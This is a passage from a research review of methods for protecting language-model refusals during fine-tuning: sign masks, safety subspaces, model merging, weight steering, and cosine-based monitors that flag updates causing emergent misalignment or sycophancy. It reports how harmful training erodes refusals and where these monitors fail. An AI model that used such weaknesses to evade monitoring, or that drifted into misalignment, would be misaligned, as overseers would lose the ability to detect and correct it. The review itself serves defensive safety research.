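| 75% | 29% | 29% | 3.36 | 3.19 |
| Whole update | 37% | 37% | 3.60 | 3.60 |

In this model, keeping a random half of the directions preserved 38% of the mathematics gain and 29% of the harm, and keeping a random three-quarters preserved 67% and 49%. Harm therefore fell by a larger share than the mathematics gain, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues say that safety improves only in proportion to the loss in task performance. This result would be expected if harm grows more than proportionally with the size of the update, as the curvature formula predicts, and in that case simply shrinking the update should help too. It isn't evidence of a safety subspace, because the directions were chosen at random.

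In Llama-2-7B, six harmfulness scores for random directions are identical to those for the purely harmful update. Two different training runs are unlikely to produce identical scores, so these need checking.

Several further checks support the main finding. When the projection was applied to one layer at a time in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, no layer separated the behaviours. The results also held in a Llama-3.2-1B model that the team had made safe with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Loss of general ability can't explain the falling harm scores, because accuracy on a broad knowledge test changed by at most about one point in the two models tested. Blanket refusal can't explain them either, because those models refused only 3–6% of harmless prompts.

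### Which updates resemble each other

Safety may have a subspace outside the top alignment directions. If so, harmful training and safety training should at least share directions, since one reduces refusals and the other increases them. The researchers took the dominant directions of each update and measured their overlap from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Two random sets of 400 directions in a space of 4,000 would score about 0.1.

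Every pair scored above chance. In the aligned models, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most, and the harmful and alignment updates were not the most similar pair in any layer. Mathematics and harmful training shared a starting model and a recipe, which may explain some of their similarity. But in the models trained only on safe answers, the mathematics update overlapped most with the safety update, although those two had different starting models. The harmful and safety data both came from the BeaverTails collection, which should have made their updates more alike.

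In a fourth experiment, the team recorded the models' activations at every layer on 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two sets of harmful text. Harmful and harmless prompts produced activations in overlapping directions, and the two harmful sets were not always closer to each other than to the mathematics problems.

The model could still distinguish harmful requests despite this last result. Suppose harmful prompts produce the activations (1, 2) and (1, −2), and word problems produce (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). Both sets span the whole plane, so their overlap is 1, yet the sign of the first number separates them perfectly. Wei and colleagues found that many attention heads can make the distinction. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering a model along a single activation direction can control its refusals, but they dispute the stronger claim that such directions form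 a stable subspace that concerns only safety and survives further training.

### Why a sign mask is a different operation

Ponkshe and colleagues tested linear projections that treat every column of a matrix alike. Their results don't rule out a nonlinear rule, a rule that depends on the prompts, or one that selects single weights. A sign mask is nonlinear because the entries it deletes depend on the update. With a safety vector of (2, 1), it turns the update (−1, 3) into (0, 3) and the reverse update, (1, −3), into (1, 0). A projection can't do this because reversing its input only reverses its output. It therefore treats an update that strengthens refusals the same way as one that weakens them.

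Refusing and complying could therefore use the same directions with opposite signs, and a sign mask might exploit this even where every projection fails. The overlap scores can't show whether this happens, because they also ignore sign.

The findings are still evidence against sign masks. IRR's safety vector comes from harmful fine-tuning, and mathematics training shared more directions with harmful training than alignment did. If the same is true of individual weights, many of the entries that IRR flags will also matter for mathematics, and its importance ranking does not take mathematics into account.

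The mixed update would make a good test of this:

1. Build a safety vector as IRR does, from harmful examples that are not in the mixture.
2. Delete increasing numbers of the entries in the mixed update that oppose it.
3. Make control edits that delete equally many entries with the same total energy, choosing them at random, by the signs of an unrelated task vector, or by the reversed signs of the safety vector.
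4. Compare the harmfulness of the edited models at equal mathematical accuracy.

The sign test would pass if it left less harm than every control. Researchers could also train a second model on only the harmless 80% of the mixture to see how safe and accurate the model would have been without the harmful examples. Repeating the test with several safety vectors would show whether the signs are stable enough to use.

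### Changing the coordinates

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, accept that safety and general learning are entangled in the stored weights, and respond by changing the coordinates. They rotate the input side of each matrix to line up with the main directions of the activations that harmful requests and refusals produce. They then freeze the 10% of rotated coefficients with the largest gradients on refusals and fine-tune the rest. These are their results for Llama-2-7B-chat after mathematics training, with attack success averaged over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak:

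| Training method | Attack success | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Freezing important weights in the stored coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| Freezing in the rotated coordinates | 6.9% | 39.0% |
| The same, with outputs reordered and sign-flipped | 8.4% | 40.0% |

Most of the protection came from the plain mask. Reordering and flipping the outputs shouldn't change which coefficients the method freezes, so any difference between the last two rows should be noise. They differ by 1.5 points in attack success, while the advantage of rotation over the plain mask is only 2.3 points.

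A second experiment supports the rotation more strongly. In a version of Llama-2-7B that had received separate safety training, freezing 10% of the stored weights cut attack success from 53.8% to 34.0%, and freezing half of them cut it to 18.4%. Freezing only 10% of the rotated coefficients cut it to 14.7%. Freezing individual entries worked much better after the rotation, so the stored coordinates are probably not the best ones for a sign test either.

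Rotation improved the separation between safety and mathematics but didn't complete it, and Kim and colleagues don't claim that it did. On new examples, the directions that the plain mask protected had 32% of the activation energy for safety prompts and 29% for mathematics. After rotation, these shares rose to 53% and 36%, so the protected directions were still heavily involved in mathematics.

A mask also depends on the examples used to make it. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) applied published methods for locating safety weights to ten sets of harmful prompts. They measured overlap by dividing the number of weights that all ten runs selected by the number that at least one run selected. With Wei and colleagues' score, the overlap for Llama-2-7B-chat was 0.29 to 0.42, depending on the threshold. Excluding weights that also mattered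 for ordinary instructions lowered it to between 0.17 and 0.24.

These figures are far above chance, since ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common. The maps do seem to share a core, but much of each map is specific to its prompts. They also tended to overlap less when the prompts were about less similar kinds of harm. A repair that ranks weights by their importance for refusing requests about drugs may therefore miss weights that matter for refusing requests about cybercrime.

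### One direction, several directions and a way back

Other researchers do report safety directions, mostly in activations. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how safety fine-tuning shifts the activations of Llama 3 8B. One dominant direction governed refusal, and smaller perpendicular directions represented features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories. These smaller directions could promote or suppress the dominant one. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, also describes refusal as having several dimensions.

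Directions for different aspects of alignment can also move separately. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), supervised fine-tuning shifted some concept directions and left others, such as the one for stereotypes, fairly stable. The shifts correlated strongly with changes in behaviour. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers largely preserved alignment. A test that summarises safety in a single vector could miss a change in one concept if the others did not move.

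*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* contrasts most sharply with Ponkshe and colleagues' work, because it links early safety loss to a single direction in activation space. Blocking movement along that direction more than halved harmfulness with little drop in task performance, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues found that removing alignment directions from weight updates lowered both harmfulness and task performance. After 100 steps, the block had changed the cosine between the model's drift and the reversion direction from 0.65 to −0.21.

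The two studies intervened on different things. The reversion direction has a sign because it points towards the model's behaviour before safety training, and the researchers blocked it during training. Ponkshe and colleagues deleted large sets of unsigned output directions from a finished weight change. The reversion researchers also don't claim to have found the only safety direction, and blocking the reversion direction reduced harmfulness but didn't eliminate it.

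A similar difference explains the apparent conflict with AsFT. Yang and colleagues found that moving a model along the chat-minus-base difference largely preserved safety, yet harmful training did extra damage through the top directions of that difference. Moving along the whole difference rescales one fixed pattern of inputs and outputs. The subspace of top directions restricts only the outputs, so an update inside it can respond to any input and can even reverse the alignment change. GuardSpace, the method of Zhang and colleagues, restricts the input side using activations on harmful prompts. The output-side projections didn't test that restriction, so their failure doesn't conflict with GuardSpace's success.

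Seth and colleagues describe safety as concentrated in a low-rank subspace that ordinary training overwrites, but they say users of their repair library should test whether safety can be separated from other abilities. A behaviour that depends on only a few directions can still share all of them with another ability, such as mathematics.

Zhang et al. (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, show that safety can be repaired despite entanglement. In five models, further training on a single safety example restored safety without reducing performance on other tasks, however many harmful examples had caused the damage. They attribute this to the low rank of the safety gradient. A weight change can therefore restore refusals and preserve task performance, but they found this change by training the damaged model on a refusal, not by sorting the changes that fine-tuning had already made.

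## Whether parameter conflict predicts which merged models fail

Merging models is a direct test of whether opposing weight changes indicate opposing behaviours. A researcher can measure how much two task vectors conflict, add both to one base model and see which abilities the merged model loses, without building a safety vector or choosing how many entries to delete. If opposite signs indicate opposing behaviours, merges with more opposite signs should fail more often.

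### The evidence from TIES

The argument that sign conflict predicts merging failures dates to experiments by Yadav and colleagues in 2023. They trimmed eleven task vectors to their largest 20% of entries and counted the weights where the remaining entries had opposite signs. As they merged more models, the share of these weights rose and the merged models lost more accuracy. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* credits these experiments with showing that sign conflicts correlate strongly with merging losses.

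But sign conflicts and accuracy loss would both increase with the number of merged models even if signs had no effect on accuracy. If each vector kept a random 20% of its entries, with random signs, two vectors would conflict at 2% of the weights and eleven would conflict at 46%. With more models, the same weights must also serve more tasks, which could lower accuracy regardless of sign. When two models were merged, some signs conflicted, yet both TIES and task arithmetic kept nearly all of the separate models' accuracy.

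The TIES ablation better shows how much electing signs helps. Leaving that step out lowered the average score from 74.5 to 73.1 in one language model and from 70.7 to 69.6 in another. Leaving out the tuned scaling factor lowered the scores more, by 2.5 and 5.2 points respectively.

Later comparisons show no consistent advantage for TIES. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, tested eight base models, merging eight fine-tuned versions at a time, each trained on a different language task. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough is as good as a feast*, merged pairs of Llama-3.1-8B models, some trained by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates fixed answers, and others by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter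 Interference*, merged eight image classifiers. The table shows the share of the separate models' performance lost in merging, so lower is better.

| Models merged | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight language tasks, mean over eight base models | 20.6% | 21.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama pairs, supervised fine-tuning | 22% | 18% | 19% |
| Llama pairs, reinforcement learning | 17% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
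| Eight image tasks, full fine-tuning | 26.7% | 22.4% | 17.9% |
| Eight image tasks, LoRA | 31.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |

TIES lost the least in two of the five rows and the most, by a wide margin, in the last. Cao and colleagues also found that the choice between five merging methods had no significant effect on the loss, whereas the choice of task had a very large one. If sign conflicts caused most of the loss, TIES, which is designed to resolve them, should have done clearly better than the other methods.

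### Twenty-eight pairs of Qwen models

To test whether conflict predicts failure, the same team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests, and merged the resulting models in all 28 possible pairs. They then correlated the merging loss with several measures of conflict. The share of weights with opposite signs had no significant correlation with the loss under any of five methods, with p-values from 0.379 to 0.882. Cosine similarity and two measures based on the size of the weight changes had no significant correlation with it either.

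The distance between the models' hidden states, the activations inside a network, did correlate with the loss. Cao and colleagues compared the last layer's hidden states on five examples from each task. The p-values were between 0.001 and 0.006 under four methods and 0.145 under DARE, whose results were erratic.

This is weak evidence that sign conflict has no effect. With 28 pairs, a correlation must exceed about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so an experiment of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about two times in three. Cao and colleagues report no correlation coefficients, but a p-value of 0.379 corresponds to a correlation of about ±0.17. If it was +0.17, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.5. They accept that their data can't rule out a relationship.

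The 28 pairs are not independent either, because they all come from the same eight models and each model appears in seven pairs. This makes the p-values unreliable, including the very low ones for hidden states. One model, trained on WNLI, a set of pronoun puzzles, had hidden states far from those of the other seven. When the team merged all eight models by plain averaging, accuracy on WNLI fell from 73.2% to 38.0%, which is worse than guessing between its two answers. An outlier like this could produce much of the correlation.

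A follow-up experiment has a similar weakness. In one group of eight LoRA models, the worst-affected task lost 70.8% of its performance. Replacing that task's model with one closer to the rest cut the worst loss to 17.8%, and a second replacement cut it to 19.1%. But the researchers replaced the model they already knew had collapsed, so almost any substitute would probably have helped.

They also offer a theorem about hidden states, part of which is simple geometry. If two models' hidden states are a distance Δ apart, a merged model's state must be at least Δ/2 from one of them. The full theorem assumes that every weighted average of the models keeps a low training loss, but this assumption fails for the merges the theorem is meant to explain.

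The share of opposite signs may add little information beyond the cosine. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of merging in a model with 421 million weights, found that pairs of specialists (models fine-tuned for one task) had changed 66.5% of their shared weights in the same direction. The arccosine formula predicts 65.0% from the cosine between the deltas alone. The study attributes the agreement to subtracting the same reference model from both specialists, rather than to cooperation between them. If a, b and v are three unrelated vectors of equal length, a − v and b − v have a cosine of 0.5, and their signs match on about 67% of the weights.

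### Cancellation and one-sided change

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, compared sign conflict with the size of the changes. They measure interference as the variance of the specialists' changes to each weight. The mean square of those changes equals the square of their average plus their variance, so the variance is the part that averaging removes.

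Variance can arise in two ways. In cancellation, specialists push a weight in opposite directions. In one-sided change, one specialist moves a weight that the other leaves alone. Here are two invented weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in specialist A | +3 | +4 |
| Change in specialist B | −3 | 0 |
| Average change | 0 | +2 |
| Mean square of the changes | 9 | 8 |
| Square of the average | 0 | 4 |
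| Variance | 9 | 4 |
| Part due to cancellation | 9 | 0 |
| Part due to one-sided change | 0 | 4 |

The cancellation ratio is the share of the total variance that comes from cancellation, here 9/13 or 0.69. The interference score is

c × √(mean variance / K)

where K is the number of specialists and c is the strength of the merge. With c at 0.5, the example scores 0.9. If every change were a hundredth as large, the score would also be a hundredth as large but the cancellation ratio would still be 0.69. The ratio therefore describes the pattern of disagreement and ignores its size.

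Lee and colleagues applied both measures to 22 merges from four model families. They called a merge destructive if its average over six benchmarks fell more than ten points below the base model's, or if it became very bad at predicting ordinary text. Seven merges were destructive and 15 were harmless, staying near or above the base. A threshold of 1.9 × 10⁻³ on the interference score caught five of the seven and flagged none of the harmless ones. These six merges show how the two measures come apart:

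| Merge | Cancellation ratio | Score (× 10⁻³) | Base model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight specialists, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.720 | 0.003 | 68.1 | 68.0 |
| Mathematics and chat, DeepSeek-7B | 0.348 | 0.228 | 46.8 | 48.1 |
| Mathematics and code, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.293 | 4.25 | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Mathematics and finance, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.036 | 0.653 | 68.1 | 37.0 |
| Two versions of a code model, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.013 | 0.190 | 68.1 | 39.3 |
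| Two versions of a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.003 | 0.002 | 59.3 | 64.5 |

Sign disagreement was worse than chance at predicting which merges were destructive. If a conflict score were predictive, a randomly chosen destructive merge would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than half the time. This happened 25% of the time for the cancellation ratio and 8% of the time for a second measure, which follows the share of opposite signs almost exactly. A developer who rejected the merges with the most sign conflict would mostly have rejected harmless ones.

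The signs in the mathematics and code merge looked ordinary. The two task vectors had opposite signs on about 42% of the weights, which is less than for two unrelated vectors and almost exactly the share their cosine of 0.26 predicts. The two versions of the code model hardly conflicted, yet merging them lowered performance by 28.8 points.

The size of the weight changes explains the results better than disagreement between the specialists does. The mean square of the changes, which does not depend on whether the specialists agree, separated the destructive merges from the harmless ones in all 22 cases. After the same scaling as the interference score, its smallest value for a destructive merge was 21 times its largest value for a harmless one. It therefore did better than the variance score that the paper recommends.

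The contrast between 0.720 and 0.293 also mostly reflects a difference in merge size. With K specialists, Lee and colleagues averaged the task vectors and then divided the average by K again, so each specialist contributed at most 1/64 of its change in the eight-model merge, compared with at most a quarter in a merge of two. A merge that barely alters the base model will rarely destroy it, however much the specialists' changes conflict. A merge also counts as "harmless" if the merged model is about as good as the base, even if it keeps none of the specialists' skills. Sign conflict might still predict the loss of those skills, which is closer to what Cao and colleagues measured.

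The merging procedure may have contributed to the collapse. It changed the feed-forward weights but left the attention weights at their base values. Since the two code models nearly agree, merging them amounts to adding about half of one model's feed-forward change without its attention change. Making the same change with a single specialist would show whether the collapse requires two.

### Predictions made before merging

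Lee and colleagues set their threshold using nine merges, then predicted the outcomes of 14 more before testing them. They got 12 right. This is stronger evidence than a correlation found afterwards, but always predicting "harmless" would have been right for nine of the 14.

Both mistakes were among the 11 merges that the score predicted to be harmless. The mathematics and finance merge collapsed, and so did the merge of two code models. The correct predictions are also less varied than they may appear, because four of the five merges above the threshold include a Qwen code model.

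The fifth was an experiment to test the effect of size. The team trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion words and word fragments each, the pair scored 0.70 × 10⁻³ and merging them was harmless. The team then trained both on about another billion at five times the learning rate. The score rose to 5.19 × 10⁻³, and the merged model fell 20.3 points below the base, as the team had predicted. Each specialist had meanwhile improved on its own kind of text.

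The harmless version of that pair scored slightly higher than the destructive mathematics and finance merge, so a low score did not guarantee a harmless merge. The team also scored 28 public pairs that included no code specialist. All of them scored below 0.86 × 10⁻³, as did the mathematics and finance merge.

### Removing conflict or shrinking the update

PRISM, the repair in the same paper, averages the task vectors, deletes entries of the average that are small compared with the disagreement in their layer, and shrinks the rest. In the mathematics and code merge, it kept 0.1% of the entries, and the average benchmark score rose from 49.5 to 67.8. TIES reached 61.1, and the base model scored 68.0.

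Most of this recovery came from shrinking the update. PRISM's update was 2.2% as long as the plain average. When Lee and colleagues scaled down every entry of the plain average by the same factor to match that length, the model scored 68.1. PRISM did somewhat better on coding problems, solving 65.9% of one set compared with 62.2% for the scaled-down average and 62.8% for the base. So selecting entries seems to have helped a little on one kind of task.

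The repaired model had also lost the mathematical skill that the merge was meant to add. On a set of hard mathematics problems it scored 30.2%, below both the mathematics specialist (53.6%) and the base model (38.2%), though it roughly kept the base model's general ability.

When conflict is low (a cancellation ratio below 0.1), PRISM leaves the average unchanged, assuming that one-sided changes hold useful knowledge. This rule helped some harmless merges, including one that scored 62.0 with it and 59.6 without it. But the two destructive merges that the score missed also had ratios below 0.1, so PRISM did not repair either one.

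### Interference inside the network

If signs in the weights mislead, an alternative is to look at activations. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) measured interference in activations exactly. Suppose an activation is 1 in the base model, 3 after adding one task vector, 2 after adding another, and 7 after adding both. If the two vectors acted independently, the activation after adding both would be 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so their interaction contributes the remaining 3.

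This interaction can be removed by subtracting 3 from the activation while the model runs. Zhu did this in merged models that had collapsed. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the whole interaction at the last layer did not change the collapsed coding score in any of the three sets of training runs. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it recovered at most 4% of the loss on standard benchmarks. Removing the interaction at every position in the text did not help either. So the merged model fails even when the two task vectors do not interact, and the cause must be the changes that each vector makes by itself. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding about size.

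Zhu also tested whether the kind of output measure that Zhu, Li and Cai used could rank four merging methods: task arithmetic, trimming alone, TIES and DARE. With the same reference for all four, the measure differed by at most 0.015 between methods, while their behavioural scores differed by 0.6 to 0.9. With a separate reference for each method, TIES had the best behaviour despite the highest measured interference, but only in the smaller model.

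Placing the same 60 coding prompts in a standard instruction template also cut the measured interference about twentyfold, although the interaction inside the network grew. The measure divides the interaction by the vectors' separate effects, which the template made about 13 times larger. A developer who tested only templated prompts would have concluded that there was almost no interference.

The distance between the merged model's internal states and those of the specialists was a much better predictor. It ranked the four methods correctly or almost correctly in every set of runs, and perfectly in the larger model on both mathematics and coding. With four methods, a perfect ranking would occur by chance one time in 24, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. It agrees with the hidden-state result from Cao and colleagues. Measuring activations instead of weights therefore helps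 only if one measures the total change in the model's state rather than the interaction between the vectors.

### Measures that do track merging success

Some measures of task vectors do help predict a merged model's accuracy. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) merged every pair of 20 image classifiers (190 pairs) using five methods, and predicted each merged model's accuracy from 28 measurements of the pair. For pairs that included a task the predictor had never seen, the average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the merging method and the model.

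The most useful measurements were gradients, which describe how each model's loss responds to changes. Ten examples per task were enough to compute them. Leaving them out lowered the correlation by 0.13 to 0.15 on average. Leaving out the direct comparisons of task vectors, such as their cosine and distance, lowered it by only about 0.01, but that drop may be small only because other measurements carry the same information. The distance between task vectors was one of five measurements that correlated in the same direction under every method. The share of opposite signs was not among the 28 measurements, though the cosine is similar to it.

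Pairs of models merged better when their task vectors responded to similar input directions. This is hard to reconcile with the common view that tasks avoid interfering by occupying separate directions. It also means that a test that counts this overlap as a warning sign could reject the pairs that merge best.

In experiments by Horoi and colleagues, the share of sign conflicts rose as merging got worse. When they lengthened the fine-tuning of image models from 256 steps to 2,048, the separate models gained 1.6 points of accuracy, while models merged by TIES or task arithmetic lost 2 to 3 points. They attribute the loss to memorisation, because late training mostly fits the hardest examples and the merged models disproportionately forgot those.

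But the overlap between changed weights, their variance and the differences in their size also increased, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of sign conflicts. Two further results count against sign conflicts as the main cause. Plain averaging, which does nothing about opposite signs, did not get worse with longer full fine-tuning. TIES resolves sign conflicts, so it should have been protected if they were the main cause, but with LoRA it fell from 66.9% to 50.7%, while task arithmetic fell only from 67.0% to 61.1%.

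The size of the weight changes also complicates the comparison between training methods. Ren and colleagues report less conflict between models trained by reinforcement learning, which also merged better. Their measure multiplies the two models' changes at each weight, keeps the negative products and takes the length of the resulting vector. Reinforcement learning changed the mathematics model about 8 times less than supervised fine-tuning did, and the code model about 11 times less, so the measure would be about 90 times smaller for the reinforcement learning pair even if the same share of weights had opposite signs.

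They did try to separate the effect of direction from that of size. Moving specialists in a random direction barely harmed them, but moving them the same distance towards the merged model harmed those trained by supervised fine-tuning. This shows that direction matters, but not that the other task caused the harm. In a plain average of two models, moving towards the merged model adds half of the other task vector and also removes half of the specialist's own.

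A more reliable definition of conflict uses the loss. *CAT Merging* (2025) defines conflict as the rise in one task's loss when another task's vector is added to that task's model, which is functional conflict in the sense used here. *Task Arithmetic in Trust Region* (2025) estimates it for each weight by multiplying one task vector's entry by the gradient of the other task's loss in the base model. A large positive product means the change moves that weight in a direction that raises the other task's loss. This rule still sorts weights one at a time, but it uses the gradient for the behaviour that might be damaged. Applied to refusals, it would need examples of harmful requests, and if refusals were already near their optimum, the gradient would be close to zero and of little use.

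### What carries over to safety

Nearly all the outcomes in these studies are capability scores, such as accuracy on mathematics, coding or image recognition. Lee and colleagues included merges with Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe content, and counted them as harmless because their average benchmark score hardly changed. They say they did not measure safety behaviour and that merged models need separate safety tests. Zhu trained a safety task vector but makes no claims about how safely the merged models behaved.

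A collapsed merge is easy to notice because the model fails at almost everything, but lost refusals are less visible. In Heimann and Jacob's experiment, mathematics training weakened refusals but raised accuracy, so it would count as a success by the standards of the merging studies.

The size threshold is also unlikely to carry over to refusals. The destructive merges mostly involve specialist models that had a lot of further training, whereas Guo and colleagues found that refusals can collapse after very little. A change far too small to damage a model's general abilities may still damage its refusals.

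Sign conflict's failure to predict collapse is more relevant, but it is mainly evidence against using the amount of disagreement to judge whether a model is safe. Wu and colleagues use signs to choose which entries to delete, and sign conflict could still be of some help there even if it predicts collapse poorly. Researchers could test the safety prediction directly by measuring how far each specialist's delta opposes a safety vector, scaling all the deltas to the same length, merging them, and checking whether the merges with the most opposition lose the most refusals.

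## Comparing a new update with the direction of a known behaviour

A developer can also compare two whole deltas instead of judging individual weights. If a reference delta comes from training that produced a known behaviour, its cosine with a new update may show whether the update is producing that behaviour too. The developer can subtract the reference delta to weaken the behaviour, as Ilharco and colleagues did with toxicity. Both uses depend on how well the reference delta isolates the behaviour, and detection also depends on how high the cosine would be for a harmless update.

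### Subtracting two opposite fine-tunes

A delta from one fine-tuning run contains everything the run taught, including the topic, format and length of the answers. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR conference, introduces contrastive weight steering, which removes much of this. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model towards a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and another copy towards the opposite. They subtract the second copy's delta from the first's, then add the result to a model to strengthen the trait or subtract it to weaken it. To make the training data, they instruct the model to show the trait or its opposite while answering simple questions. They then delete the instruction before training.

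Here is the subtraction on three invented weights. Weight 1 affects only the format of the answers, which both runs learn.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta from training towards the trait | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Delta from training away from the trait | +0.6 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Difference | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| New update that learns only the format | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The new update has a cosine of 0.86 with the delta from training towards the trait, so a detector that used only this delta would wrongly flag the update. The update's cosine with the difference is 0.

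Subtraction cancels only what both runs learn equally. If the sycophantic answers are longer than the others, the effect of that difference stays in the result. Random differences between the runs don't cancel either. When the two runs move the model equally far in opposite directions, the trait part of the vector doubles while independent noise grows only about 1.4 times. But an aligned model has little to learn from training against evil, so the second run may add mostly noise.

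Wu and colleagues' safety vector lacks this control, so it includes whatever the model learned about the format of the questions and answers from the single harmful fine-tuning run. A second run on the same questions, with refusals as the answers, would provide the control.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* compares weight steering with activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal signals while it runs. In the paper's experiments, weight steering often generalised further and gave more control over behaviour on unfamiliar prompts before it damaged general abilities. On sycophancy, its advantage was greatest when success required changing an answer's content, not just its tone. When used to steer models towards evil, it also carried over better to multiple-choice questions about whether to act ethically.

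They also tried to restore refusals in a model they had trained to answer GSM8K problems without ever refusing. They built a refusal direction from a narrow set of blatantly harmful questions, then tested the model on harmful questions phrased like school mathematics. Weight steering restored refusals on these questions, but activation steering with the same refusal data did not. Mixing refusal examples into the mathematics training also generalised surprisingly far, so it is a simple alternative to weight steering.

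The evidence on side effects is limited because the researchers measured them with narrow multiple-choice tests. They also compared their method with only one kind of activation steering. Since the edit adds or subtracts the entire vector, its success doesn't show that the sign of any single entry is meaningful.

### Similarity to an "evil" direction

The same kind of vector can also be used to detect updates that cause misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned models on datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and on control datasets, then measured the cosine between each weight update and an "evil" direction. They built one version of this direction from emergent misalignment data and another from answers to personality questions. The cosine distinguished the updates trained on misalignment data from the controls, with a few exceptions. The personality version is the more demanding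 test, because a direction built from one set of bad advice might match an update trained on another set just because the texts are similar.

This kind of monitoring is attractive because it doesn't require finding a prompt that makes the model misbehave. But *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* calls the evidence preliminary, and the researchers doubt that the monitoring would be useful in practice. A developer can do little with a single number that may be unreliable. A direction built from misalignment that people can recognise may also miss other kinds, and it would not reveal misalignment that arises from a model's reasoning while it runs.

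A cosine can also mislead without a benign comparison, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf measured how strongly the model preferred misaligned answers to aligned ones on prompts unrelated to the training data, computed the gradient of that preference, and compared this gradient with the first training step on several datasets. The optimiser's first step moves every weight by the same amount, so the comparison depends only on the gradient and the signs of the step's entries.

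| Direction compared | Cosine with the misalignment gradient |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.0000029 |
| First step on insecure code | 0.0192 |
| First step on ordinary chat | 0.0233 |
| First step on insecure code with the link between prompts and answers destroyed | 0.0316 |

The cosine for insecure code is thousands of times larger than for a random direction, but the cosine for harmless chat is higher still. A developer who calibrated the test on random vectors would flag every dataset in the table.

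Nadaf found a small effect in a matched comparison of insecure code with the same code framed as educational. The insecure version pushed harder towards misaligned answers on 69% of 75 groups of prompts, and the average difference was about 7% of what the two versions had in common. This effect did not appear in the models' answers after training, where insecure code led to 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers and educational code to 4.5–8.0%.

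The finished updates of three published models that are broadly misaligned had even lower cosines, five to seven times lower than the first step on insecure code. The total update from a long training run need not point along the steepest slope at its start. The result is therefore limited evidence about the evil direction, which comes from finished fine-tuning runs and is compared with finished updates. But it does show that a gradient at the starting weights can be a poor reference for a finished model.

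Nadaf also tested whether a direction that controls behaviour in the activations is useful in the weights. Removing a small set of "persona" directions from the activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, but it also eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. Blocking the same directions in the weight gradient had no effect (26.6% misaligned answers compared with 26.7%). Subtracting the persona component from a finished update, of which it made up only 0.3%, didn't help either. Contrastive weight steering takes its direction from fine-tuned weights, so it may avoid this problem.

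### Drift towards danger without opposition to safety

The choice of reference matters just as much for refusals. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B drifted towards danger directions while barely moving along the safety direction, and they later saw the same pattern in all six combinations of three models and two datasets. When the number of examples increased from 3,000 to 50,000, the drift along one danger direction grew from about 8 to 12, and the final safety score fell from 3.8 to −0.3.

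A faulty safety direction doesn't explain this, because adding that direction to the starting weights made the model safer. Adding a danger direction made it less safe, but the two directions are not opposites, because they came from different data and different kinds of training. Suppose the safety direction is (1, 0) and the danger direction is (0, 1). An update of (0, 3) moves far towards danger without moving against the safety direction. A test that measures only opposition to the safety direction would therefore show no conflict. In a sign test on a large model, the update and the safety direction would disagree on about half the weights, which is the chance level.

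Wang and colleagues then used the directions to score individual training examples. For each example they compute one gradient step. In each weight matrix, they take the step's cosine with the danger direction and subtract its cosine with the safety direction, then add up the results. They checked the scores by fine-tuning separate models on the 1,000 riskiest and the 1,000 safest examples from Dolly. These are the attack success rates for Qwen3-8B:

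| Score | Riskiest examples | Safest examples | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger minus safety | 71.3% | 2.6% | 68.7 |
| Danger only | 68.4% | 3.8% | 64.5 |
| Safety only | 27.1% | 6.2% | 20.9 |
| Danger minus safety, without adjusting for the length of the step | 13.1% | 0.6% | 12.5 |

Looking only for movement away from safety produced a third of the gap that looking for movement towards danger did.

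When examples were grouped by score, attack success fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest in 10 of 12 settings, which covered two danger directions, three models and two datasets. The average gap between the riskiest and safest groups was 49.9 points. A reward model that scored only the text of the examples produced a gap of 43.8 points, but it ordered the groups in between correctly in only one of six settings. Scores computed on Llama also ranked examples for Qwen, and vice versa, so they must partly reflect the examples themselves, not just one model's weights.

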